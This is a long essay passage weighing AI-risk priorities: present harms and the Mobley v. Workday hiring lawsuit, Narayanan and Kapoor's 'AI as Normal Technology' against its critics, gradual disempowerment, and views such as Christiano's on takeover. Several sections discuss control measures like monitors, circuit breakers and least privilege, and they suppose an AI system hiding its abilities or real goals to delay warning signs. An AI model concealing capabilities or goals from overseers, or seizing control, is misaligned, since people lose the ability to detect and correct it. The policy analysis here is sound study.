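The simplest argument is that present harms are documented and have identifiable victims. A researcher can run a thousand photographs through a face-recognition product, count the mistakes, and count again after the company changes the product. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction this way. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers outside Gebru's group, points out that present harms already have rigorous studies and proposed remedies. This is a good reason to expect money spent on these harms to achieve something. It doesn't show that they are the largest, since the easiest harms to document need not be the worst.

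Another argument for putting present harms first is that courts can already hold companies responsible for them, since discrimination, fraud and negligence were illegal before anyone used AI to commit them. In October 2026 Gebru complained that technology leaders talk about superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby for self-regulation to avoid being "liable through existing laws", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). In an interview with WIRED, which Moskovitz (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, she compared AI models that "went rogue" to a bridge that falls down, where people ask who built it so badly rather than why it decided to collapse.

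Present-harms advocates also care about who bears the damage. An employer or a border agency chooses to install an AI system, but the applicant or migrant has to live with its mistakes. Gebru argued in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the bias starts with the training data, because the internet "represents hegemonic views" and even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". An exchange recounted in Duran's *The REAL danger of AI* (2026) shows how this concern affects the ranking. In 2015 Gebru asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. By her account, he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Musk was ranking the two dangers by their worst outcome, which leaves out who suffers from the less extreme ones. With climate change, those are largely people who did little to cause it.

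This is a moral argument, so the expected-value calculation cannot settle it. But extinction would also kill people with little power, who have no more say over whether a company risks it than over whether an employer buys screening software. Concern for them could therefore also be a reason to stop the race.

Finally, these critics argue that forecasts of superintelligence rest on weaker evidence than reports of present harm. Richards and colleagues write that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasters look further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around such forecasts. They compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They add that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids because an impact is improbable and other problems are more pressing. But astronomers have evidence that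 the asteroid risk is low, because they can use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often large asteroids strike. Nobody has a similar record for superintelligence, so anyone who treats it like an asteroid is assuming the low probability that is in dispute.

Gebru also distrusts the evidence for what AI can do now. In *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview, she told Satyanarayana (2026) that her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that researchers neglected basic practices such as documenting their work and keeping training data out of their tests. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong, and that working there makes them less reliable. Marcus is more careful about Jacob Coxon's five-year warning. He thinks Coxon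 can testify to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of what he says is speculative or outside his expertise.

A poor record of prediction is a reason to be unsure how fast AI will progress, not a reason to expect slow progress. Sceptics have also made wrong predictions, as Pinker did about larger models.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in San Francisco over alleged discrimination by Workday's AI hiring tools shows how these arguments apply in practice. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to identify the skills in a job posting and in an applicant's materials, then grades the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it on or off. The plaintiffs also challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch,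 which brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers.

Derek Mobley, who sued in February 2023, is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and was rejected every time. One of those jobs had requirements that matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. Another time he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at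 1:50 a.m., which suggested to him that no person had read the application.

Workday replied that it only sells software and that anti-discrimination law did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law forbids discrimination by employers, and defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company would not count just because an employer used its program to sort workers by date of birth, since the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions.

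Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out everyone who had attended a historically Black college, and sold it to employers who did not know what it did. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law did not reach the vendor, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that a distinction between software and human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

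The judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because he had given no facts to support it. She allowed a claim of disparate impact to proceed, which means that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever anyone intended. To win, the plaintiffs must identify the practice, show a significant disparity, and show that the practice caused it. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools assess only qualifications and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". That answers a charge of deliberate bias better than one of disparate impact, because a tool that is never given an applicant's race or age may still be given the name of the college and the year of graduation, which can indicate them.

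The case has grown since then. In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Four of them had already described sending hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews. The request had to clear only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), and Lin did not decide whether the software discriminated. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so the question may well return on appeal. By June she had also let newer claims under California law proceed, according to People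 of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover its screening of applicants outside California for jobs elsewhere, but Lin said the company could be liable for what it did at its California headquarters.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those people. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused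 the rejections. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday's point about the 500 employers proves little so far, because most applications fail everywhere. It would matter a great deal if the rejection rates also turned out to be the same. Mobley's long run of rejections is also weaker evidence than it seems. Some applicants have worse chances than others, and people who receive offers stop applying, while those who don't may send out hundreds of applications. Long runs of rejections are therefore more common than the average offer rate suggests. In 2024 there was about one offer for every 13 applications, and if every application had had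 that chance, fewer than one person in 2,000 would have failed 100 times in a row. Only a comparison between groups can show whether the software made things worse for older or Black applicants, and so far nobody has published a convincing one.

So Workday is not yet an example of documented harm, but it does illustrate what Gebru and colleagues mean when they write that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Mobley could name a company, take it to court, and make it explain under oath how its product works. If he wins, the court can order a remedy. The case also shows the weakness of relying on existing law alone, because almost four years after Mobley sued, the two sides are still arguing over which applicants the software ever scored. A rule that made employers tell applicants when AI had graded them would settle that without a lawsuit, and it is close to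 the transparency that Gebru and colleagues asked for in 2023.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Mobley's lawsuit depends on a living plaintiff, a company that obeys court orders, and a court that can enforce them. None of these would exist after human extinction, and the last two might not survive a permanent loss of control over AI. A system of accountability that begins after someone is harmed cannot deal with either outcome.

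Gebru's comparison with a bridge is part of an answer. Engineers need permits before they build, so accountability in her sense can begin before a collapse. But inspectors can approve a bridge because they know what makes bridges fall. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, as MIRI argues, no honest inspector could approve it. Applied strictly, Gebru's standard would then prohibit the same systems that MIRI wants to ban, though Gebru regards them as a fantasy.

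Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could cause extinction but think that people would see it coming. Like Pinker, they argue that AI depends on people. Before an AI system could do without them, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene, as would autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction. Until such warning signs appear, they would fund some research on extinction risk but not make the risk a global priority. They also expect work on present problems to help later. For instance, better defences against AI-assisted scams would make it harder for a superintelligent system to manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons on its behalf.

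This plan is reasonable if the checkpoints are visible and somebody is ready to act at each one, but neither is certain. A company that automates a chip factory will present it as ordinary progress, and by the time the whole supply chain runs without people, too many businesses may depend on it for any government to switch it off. A system that hid its abilities would also give less warning. For the plan to work, governments therefore have to prepare before the danger appears, deciding which steps should trigger a halt and who can order one.

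### How far the view depends on AI being weak

In 2021 Gebru, Bender and their co-authors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. Many people concluded that such models could not reason and would never become very capable. In their 2023 statement, the same critics dismissed "human-competitive intelligence" as a hypothetical risk.

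That position is hard to maintain now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. One can still argue that these systems do not understand what they write in the way a person does, but people who used that claim to predict what AI would be unable to do have been proved wrong. Gebru's view has changed little. In November 2026 she told Duran that she keeps having to explain to journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist", and that when they ask how she knows, she replies that she is the wrong person to ask. She is right that people who predict a godlike machine should have to supply the evidence. But AI could be dangerous without being godlike, and a system that outperforms the best mathematicians is already evidence of how far AI can go.

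The argument that there is too little evidence of extinction risk is now much weaker. It used to apply both to the claim that AI would become extremely capable and to the claim that capable AI would take control. The first claim can now be partly checked by observation, while the second still rests mostly on theory and on experiments in artificial conditions. People who want to put present harms first can still point out how little direct evidence there is that AI would take control, but they should no longer rely on the idea that AI isn't capable.

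The other arguments do not depend on AI being weak. Better technology may reduce the present harms that come from systems failing, as it reduced the errors in face analysis. But other harms come from systems that work, and these could grow as the technology improves, because a more capable AI is better at surveillance and fraud and can replace more workers. The people with the least power would probably still bear most of the harm, and the companies that own the systems would gain more power over them.

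The legal argument also holds, up to a point. Lin's reasoning depends on what job an employer has handed over, and she rejected any distinction between a human agent and an automated one. Workday would therefore be as responsible for a highly capable hiring system as for a crude one, unless it could no longer control the system or the courts could no longer control the company. People who put extinction first worry about those cases.

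Autonomous weapons now appear among the present harms too, although Gebru and colleagues did not mention them in 2023. Richards and colleagues include the military misuse of AI among the pressing risks, and argue that flawed systems are more likely than superintelligent ones to cause mass death by accident. A Nature editorial, which the AI Now Institute republished in part, warns that an arms race in AI-powered military technology is already under way and makes "catastrophic conflict" more likely. Weapons do not fit the usual contrast between small, certain harms and enormous, speculative ones, because armies are developing them today and a mistake could start a war. Lawsuits also help least with weapons, because the family of someone killed by a drone in error would find it far harder to sue a foreign army than Mobley found it to sue a software company. The rules would therefore have to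 bind armies before they used the weapons.

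## The case for putting institutions and policy design first

Somebody has to write rules like these, check that people obey them, and revise them when they fail. Supporters of the institutions-first view would build that capacity now, because governments will need it whether MIRI or Gebru is right about what the main danger is.

The fullest statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge of them. They think people can stay in charge of AI too, without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published a few months later by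 the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*.

### From a capable model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps in AI's development and spread. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide to use those products. Finally, the technology spreads through society, which may mean reorganising companies and changing laws. Most benefits and harms arrive in the later steps, so a laboratory could make a sudden leap while the economy changed slowly.

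Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, its effect barely showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and learned to hire, train and manage people differently. AI may be following a similar course. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that AI saved a lot of time when people used it, about a quarter of those hours, but had a small effect on the economy because the hours were few.

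They argue that several "speed limits" slow the process, including safety. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Another limit is that learning from mistakes takes longer when they can hurt people. AlphaZero, a successor of the Go program described earlier, mastered its games in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades. Progress is also slowed because much of what workers know is unwritten, and because economic policies and drugs need trials on real people.

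In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) applied the same reasoning to software engineers. They decide what to build, write the code, and deliver it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for the result. Writing the code was about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects.

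The AI Futures Project thinks this argument focuses on the most cautious users, and that the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can consult a chatbot right away without asking anyone. The Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) instead cites an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors in that survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now, which people can measure. In November 2026, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel still described adoption as "boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk published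 in the newsletter How to Think About Technology.

The AI Futures Project has a better argument than the one about doctors. In its scenario, the only adopters that matter much are AI companies, the government and the armed forces. An AI company can use a new model for AI research the day it is ready, with hardly any regulation to delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They are persuasive about the wider economy, but how hospitals and factories adopt AI is a poor guide to what happens inside a company that uses AI to build better AI.

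### Control without superhuman alignment

MIRI expects very capable AI to acquire power, so it thinks the outcome depends entirely on the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. They still consider alignment useful, for instance in reducing offensive or biased answers, but they would not rely on it heavily.

They favour methods between trusting a system completely and making a person approve its every action, which tends to lead the person to approve without checking. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitors can call in a person when the system behaves oddly, and circuit breakers can stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Engineers can follow the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a system only the access it needs for its task. They can also make its actions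 reversible, and have simpler, more reliable AI systems supervise more capable ones.

This would be hopeless against a mind vastly superior to any human, but they doubt that the idea of such a mind makes sense. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have gained through tools and knowledge rather than better brains. AI is one more tool, so progress in AI also makes people more capable. They predict that relatively few real-world tasks will be like chess, where AI far outperforms well-equipped humans. In particular, they expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

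The AI Futures Project answers by citing a joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define (a snake can be longer than a person and much lighter), yet a jumbo jet is plainly bigger. The Project also sees no reason why the best humans should be exactly at the limit of forecasting or persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this misses their point, because they never assumed that biology fixes human ability. They think forecasting depends more on good data and training than on raw computation, so experts with simple software can already forecast nearly as well as possible.

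The AI Futures Project agrees that control methods are valuable while AI is near the human level, because they give people more time, but it expects them to fail later. It borrows a comparison from computer security, in which a good password protects you from an ordinary criminal but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Agencies that face such enemies also try to make sure that their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

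Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic because an AI system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before it could run a factory. The AI Futures Project responds with the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an update that nobody seemed to have tested. Its developer took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

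A chatbot's rant is far less serious than an AI controlling a power station, so the Grok case weakens the argument only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples are more revealing. Among self-driving car companies, the careful Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and General Motors decided to close it. Social media companies suffered much less for neglecting safety, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Markets and regulators punish failures that people can see and trace to a product. An AI system that hid its real goal would not produce such failures until late, so its case is closer to social media than to cars. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and correctly point out that developers can examine a model's internals, but they concede that this helps only as far as interpretability research succeeds.

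### Making policy without agreed odds

The case for putting extinction first relies on an expected-value calculation, which needs an estimate of how much a programme reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can use such estimates. An insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but AI catastrophe has neither a past record nor a precise model. Nobody can be confident whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, let alone by how much.

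They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but further measurements all but ruled out an impact. They argue that the risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, so more observation can't resolve it.

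The AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent. Forecasters of nuclear war also have to rely on judgement, and they disagree widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also recalls that in early March 2020, some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan, but waiting for proof would have meant acting too late.

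The distinction identifies the questions where research could help most, but it is a bad reason for delay. Astronomers had years to keep measuring the asteroid YR4 before its possible impact in 2032. Nobody knows when an AI disaster might happen, and the disaster itself could be the first conclusive evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat better evidence as a policy goal in its own right, rather than simply wait for it. Very little research exists on how criminals actually use AI, for example, and the main database of AI incidents is compiled from news reports, which cover only what journalists notice. Governments could fund that research, require companies to report on use and failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would change a decision. They could also consider whether a proposed rule would make the risks easier to study. More outsiders can study an open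 model, while a company that keeps its model private can more easily monitor how customers use it.

In the meantime they would choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also draw on liberal political theory to argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against AI bias would pass that test, and it is hard to see how all of them would. The principle also covers only the freedom of people who want to build or use AI, though people who never agreed to run the risk have a claim too.

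### Resilience in place of restriction

Resilience is a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Building it requires work in advance, but does not require predicting exactly what will go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor sort possible measures by whether they would help in both of the futures people argue about. The table shows their assessment and the restrictions they oppose.

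| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a free press and fair labour markets | Helps | Helps |
| Building expertise in government, requiring transparency, cooperating internationally | Helps | Helps |
| Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators | Helps | Could make AI harder to control |
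| Restricting who may build powerful AI | Concentrates power and weakens resilience | Might help contain it |

Fraud illustrates their approach. A criminal may ask an AI model for a persuasive email to trick an employee into revealing a password. The model can't determine whether the email is for marketing or theft, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or let the criminal through. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Their approach to biological weapons would likewise place safeguards mainly where someone has to buy materials or get an order past a screening system.

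"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects what it calls nonproliferation, meaning export controls, licences to build powerful AI, and bans on models that anyone can download. It argues that enforcement would need ever more intrusive surveillance, because much of the necessary knowledge is already public and training keeps getting cheaper, and that criminals would ignore the licences.

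Restrictions could also make things worse. If only a few companies may build advanced AI, most of the economy will run on their models, and one flaw could expose everybody at once. In the 2000s, computer worms spread in a similar way through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' staff would have the access needed for serious safety research. Defenders who use AI to find and fix weaknesses in software might lose it, while determined attackers trained their own. A country that had relied on keeping AI in safe hands would have little to fall back on if somebody stole a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that central control encourages companies to give AI more authority and more private data, so that it can judge which requests are safe. They think this creates the powerful systems that people feared.

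According to the AI Futures Project, hardly anyone wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies unregulated. Most proposals would regulate those companies or seek treaties between countries, which could reduce the concentration of power. It adds that governments sometimes need a few points of control. For example, sanctions on a terrorist group are easier to enforce through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. And arming defenders with AI doesn't help if their systems are misaligned too.

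The argument about concentrated power is a convincing objection to a licensing scheme that lets a few companies keep racing. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's proposal, which would stop those companies too. A worldwide ban would instead concentrate power in the governments that enforced it, and how dangerous that would be depends on who runs them.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Changing course is difficult with open models because, while a government can lift a restriction later, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the aim is to keep options open, this is a reason to be more cautious about the most capable open models than about anything else in the table.

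### How smaller failures could become permanent

People who take extinction risk seriously can also have reason to put institutions first. In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" existential risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" existential risk, in which many lesser harms build up. Society could survive manipulation, insecure computer systems or economic disruption individually, but together they leave institutions so weak that a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

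*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how a catastrophe could happen without even a final shock. One of the co-authors is David Krueger, who wants extinction risk to override other priorities. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a selfish ruler has to keep enough of them content. If AI can do the work, collect the revenue and fight the wars, that pressure fades. Each employer or ministry that hands a task to AI may be making a sensible choice, and one that refuses may lose to a competitor that doesn't. The losses also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power have less political influence, and so less chance of changing the rules that weaken them economically. The result could be an existential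 catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even if no AI system plots against people.

A slow process can add up to a large risk. If the chance of an irreversible breakdown were 1% a year, to take an illustrative figure, it would be about 39% over 50 years. Reforms that halved the yearly chance would lower the total to about 22%, a far bigger cut than any programme in the earlier table of expected lives saved.

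AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, uses a similar argument to defend its own priorities. In the organisation's September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI poses long-term risks but object to centring everything else on superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with human-like general abilities. They argue that human-rights violations could erode democracy, leaving countries unable to cooperate and humanity unable to deal with threats to its existence. They consider this path to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, and think people who study extinction neglect it because it is hard to model.

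They acknowledge that this would take empirical research to establish. As it stands, Pinker's complaint about extinction scenarios could also be made here, since each step in the chain may not happen. Countries have recovered from dictatorship many times. Kulveit and colleagues do more to explain why recovery might be impossible this time. They argue that rulers in the past needed the people they oppressed, but might not need them with sufficiently capable AI.

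Müller and Spielkamp also criticise the reasoning behind the extinction-first view. They say that it treats AGI as inevitable, presents guesses as mathematics, and adds up endless future generations in a way that leaves no room for the rights of people alive now. Some of these criticisms are wrong, since people who campaign for a ban don't think AGI is inevitable, and the calculation described earlier counts only the living. But Müller and Spielkamp correctly argue that rights are not just another quantity to add to the sum. If a government may not imprison an innocent person to make a thousand others slightly happier, it should not decide AI policy by expected value alone either.

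In practice, AlgorithmWatch works on problems similar to those Gebru raises. It develops methods for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights and investigates the conditions of workers who train AI. It has also tested chatbots' election safeguards in Germany and Switzerland and found that they failed to protect regional candidates. Müller and Spielkamp argue that this work prevents harm today and would leave behind institutions "capable of facing whatever future arrives".

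Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Kasirzadeh than to MIRI, but they don't go as far as she does. They expect AI to worsen inequality, surveillance, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy, mainly because people and companies will use it to pursue their own interests. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. One reason may be that they expect people to keep economically valuable work, much of it specifying what AI should do and supervising it. That expectation becomes harder to hold as AI gets better at supervising itself, and anyone who doubts it has more reason to fear gradual disempowerment.

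If that fear is justified, people who strengthen courts, unions or election authorities reduce existential risk even if they never study superintelligence. But not every AI regulation reduces that risk. Correcting one unfair hiring tool would help people like Derek Mobley, but it affects humanity's long-term prospects only if it also preserves their power to challenge automated decisions about them.

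### Whether "normal" concedes too much

The AI Futures Project finds the word "normal" complacent about AI's power. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given on 23 November, the education-technology critic Audrey Watters (2026) objects instead that the word is complacent about the AI industry. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, and asks what changed. She suspects that people have grown used to the false claims, and doesn't think AI now works as advertised.

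Watters's deeper objection is that calling AI "normal" places it in a story of progress, in which technology moves in one direction and society has to go along. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* describes how companies and the military shaped industrial automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers are not independent agents of progress, because they need the approval of the powerful to practise their profession. Watters thinks that people who predict doom and people who promise abundance are both wrong to tell the public it has no choice.

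This description of the essay is partly unfair. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own course, and they say that AI is not mundane. In their guide, they granted that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but said it would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. In his keynote, Narayanan came close to Watters on one point. He said that a future in which AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the systems were perfectly aligned, and that people who rely on alignment to make such a future safe have given up too early.

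She has a point about the burden of proof, though. Narayanan and Kapoor devote part of their essay to how training, public data and clearer laws can help AI spread, and their examples of regulation mostly make AI safer to adopt. Resilience also requires people to adjust to a technology that somebody else has decided to build, a demand that Gebru and her co-authors had already rejected. A school that considers only how to use AI safely, for example, has already assumed that it should use AI. Building capable institutions should include making them able to refuse AI, which is compatible with resilience.

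### What the progress of 2026 changes

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and that the field was nowhere close to achieving this. By July 2026 Narayanan was more guarded. He told the researchers in Seoul that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", gave self-improvement as an example, and said that companies might achieve some form of it in the laboratory. He still didn't expect it to lead automatically to humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence, which he regards as separate developments. A self-improving system that designed a cancer drug would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

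He based part of this on creativity. He argued that AI is much better at tasks where someone can check the result, and that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart perhaps from a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. This argument has held up poorly, because the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results followed within months. A proof is the kind of result people can check, but being able to check it does not tell anyone how to find it, and it is no longer plausible to describe AI's discoveries as a few narrow exceptions.

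The 2025 essay's doubts about the pace of research have also held up poorly. It suggested that AI researchers might be slowing themselves down by crowding around established ideas, but if they were, the technology still advanced quickly. The wording of the predictions about forecasting and persuasion matters. Narayanan and Kapoor did not count experiments in which people give a bonus to charity as evidence of dangerous persuasion, since people often give voluntarily. AI could therefore become extremely good at raising money for charity without refuting them. But that is not very reassuring, because demagogues and swindlers usually persuade people that what they are being asked to do is in their own interest.

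The claims about how AI spreads through the economy have held up better. AI's famous mathematical proofs do not make drug trials shorter or reorganise factories. Narayanan's team has also measured whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are reliable as well as capable. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always manage the same 70% of tasks, and a company could then use it for those. If it instead fails unpredictably, it is of little use without supervision. The team also tested whether agents can handle small changes, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that people can repair. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

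That gap protects jobs better than it protects people from misuse. A bank can't tolerate a system that unpredictably mishandles three payments in ten, but a hacker whose attack fails three times in ten can try again. The gap also offers little protection against an AI company that uses its own models for research, where staff can discard the failures and keep what works. The framework is weakest here, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. A company that uses a model to develop its successor is doing both, out of sight of the regulators who oversee hospitals and banks.

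Their policy advice depends less on these predictions than their critics sometimes suggest. The AI Futures Project calls them "maybe 75% allies" and, like them, supports transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and international cooperation. In November 2025 the two teams jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, although the AI Futures Project still expected AI to transform the world within a decade and the other team expected gradual change. Governments can adopt the measures both teams support without deciding which forecast is right.

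Governments must eventually decide whether to adopt the measures that would help in one future and hurt in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". They were planning to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system for when agents cross important thresholds. A warning is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not said which threshold should make a government stop promoting open models and start restricting them. By their own reasoning, a government should choose that threshold before the warning comes, because afterwards it will lack the time and agreement to do so.

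## Where prominent figures stand and who has changed their mind

Governments that try to set such a threshold will get conflicting advice. Some of the best-known people in AI think it could take control within a few years, and others think that is fantasy. Yet people who disagree about this sometimes ask for the same laws.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, in September 2026. That November he gave three lectures in Toronto in a series that Geoffrey Hinton organises. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened with the point he thought most important, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems would run things on Earth as people do now, and that an American president could no more stop them than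 a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he leaves death out of the definition because he thinks the end of human self-determination would be terrible even if everyone survived.

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect them from theft. He explains in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), that a company that saw its models going wrong might want to slow down, but this would achieve little if a rival country could steal the models or methods and continue the work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He thinks fixing this would take months, perhaps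 up to 12, and admits that few people share his view.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, wants a pause now. In an October TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He chose roughly even odds, without claiming precision, because several basic disputes about AI remain open and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

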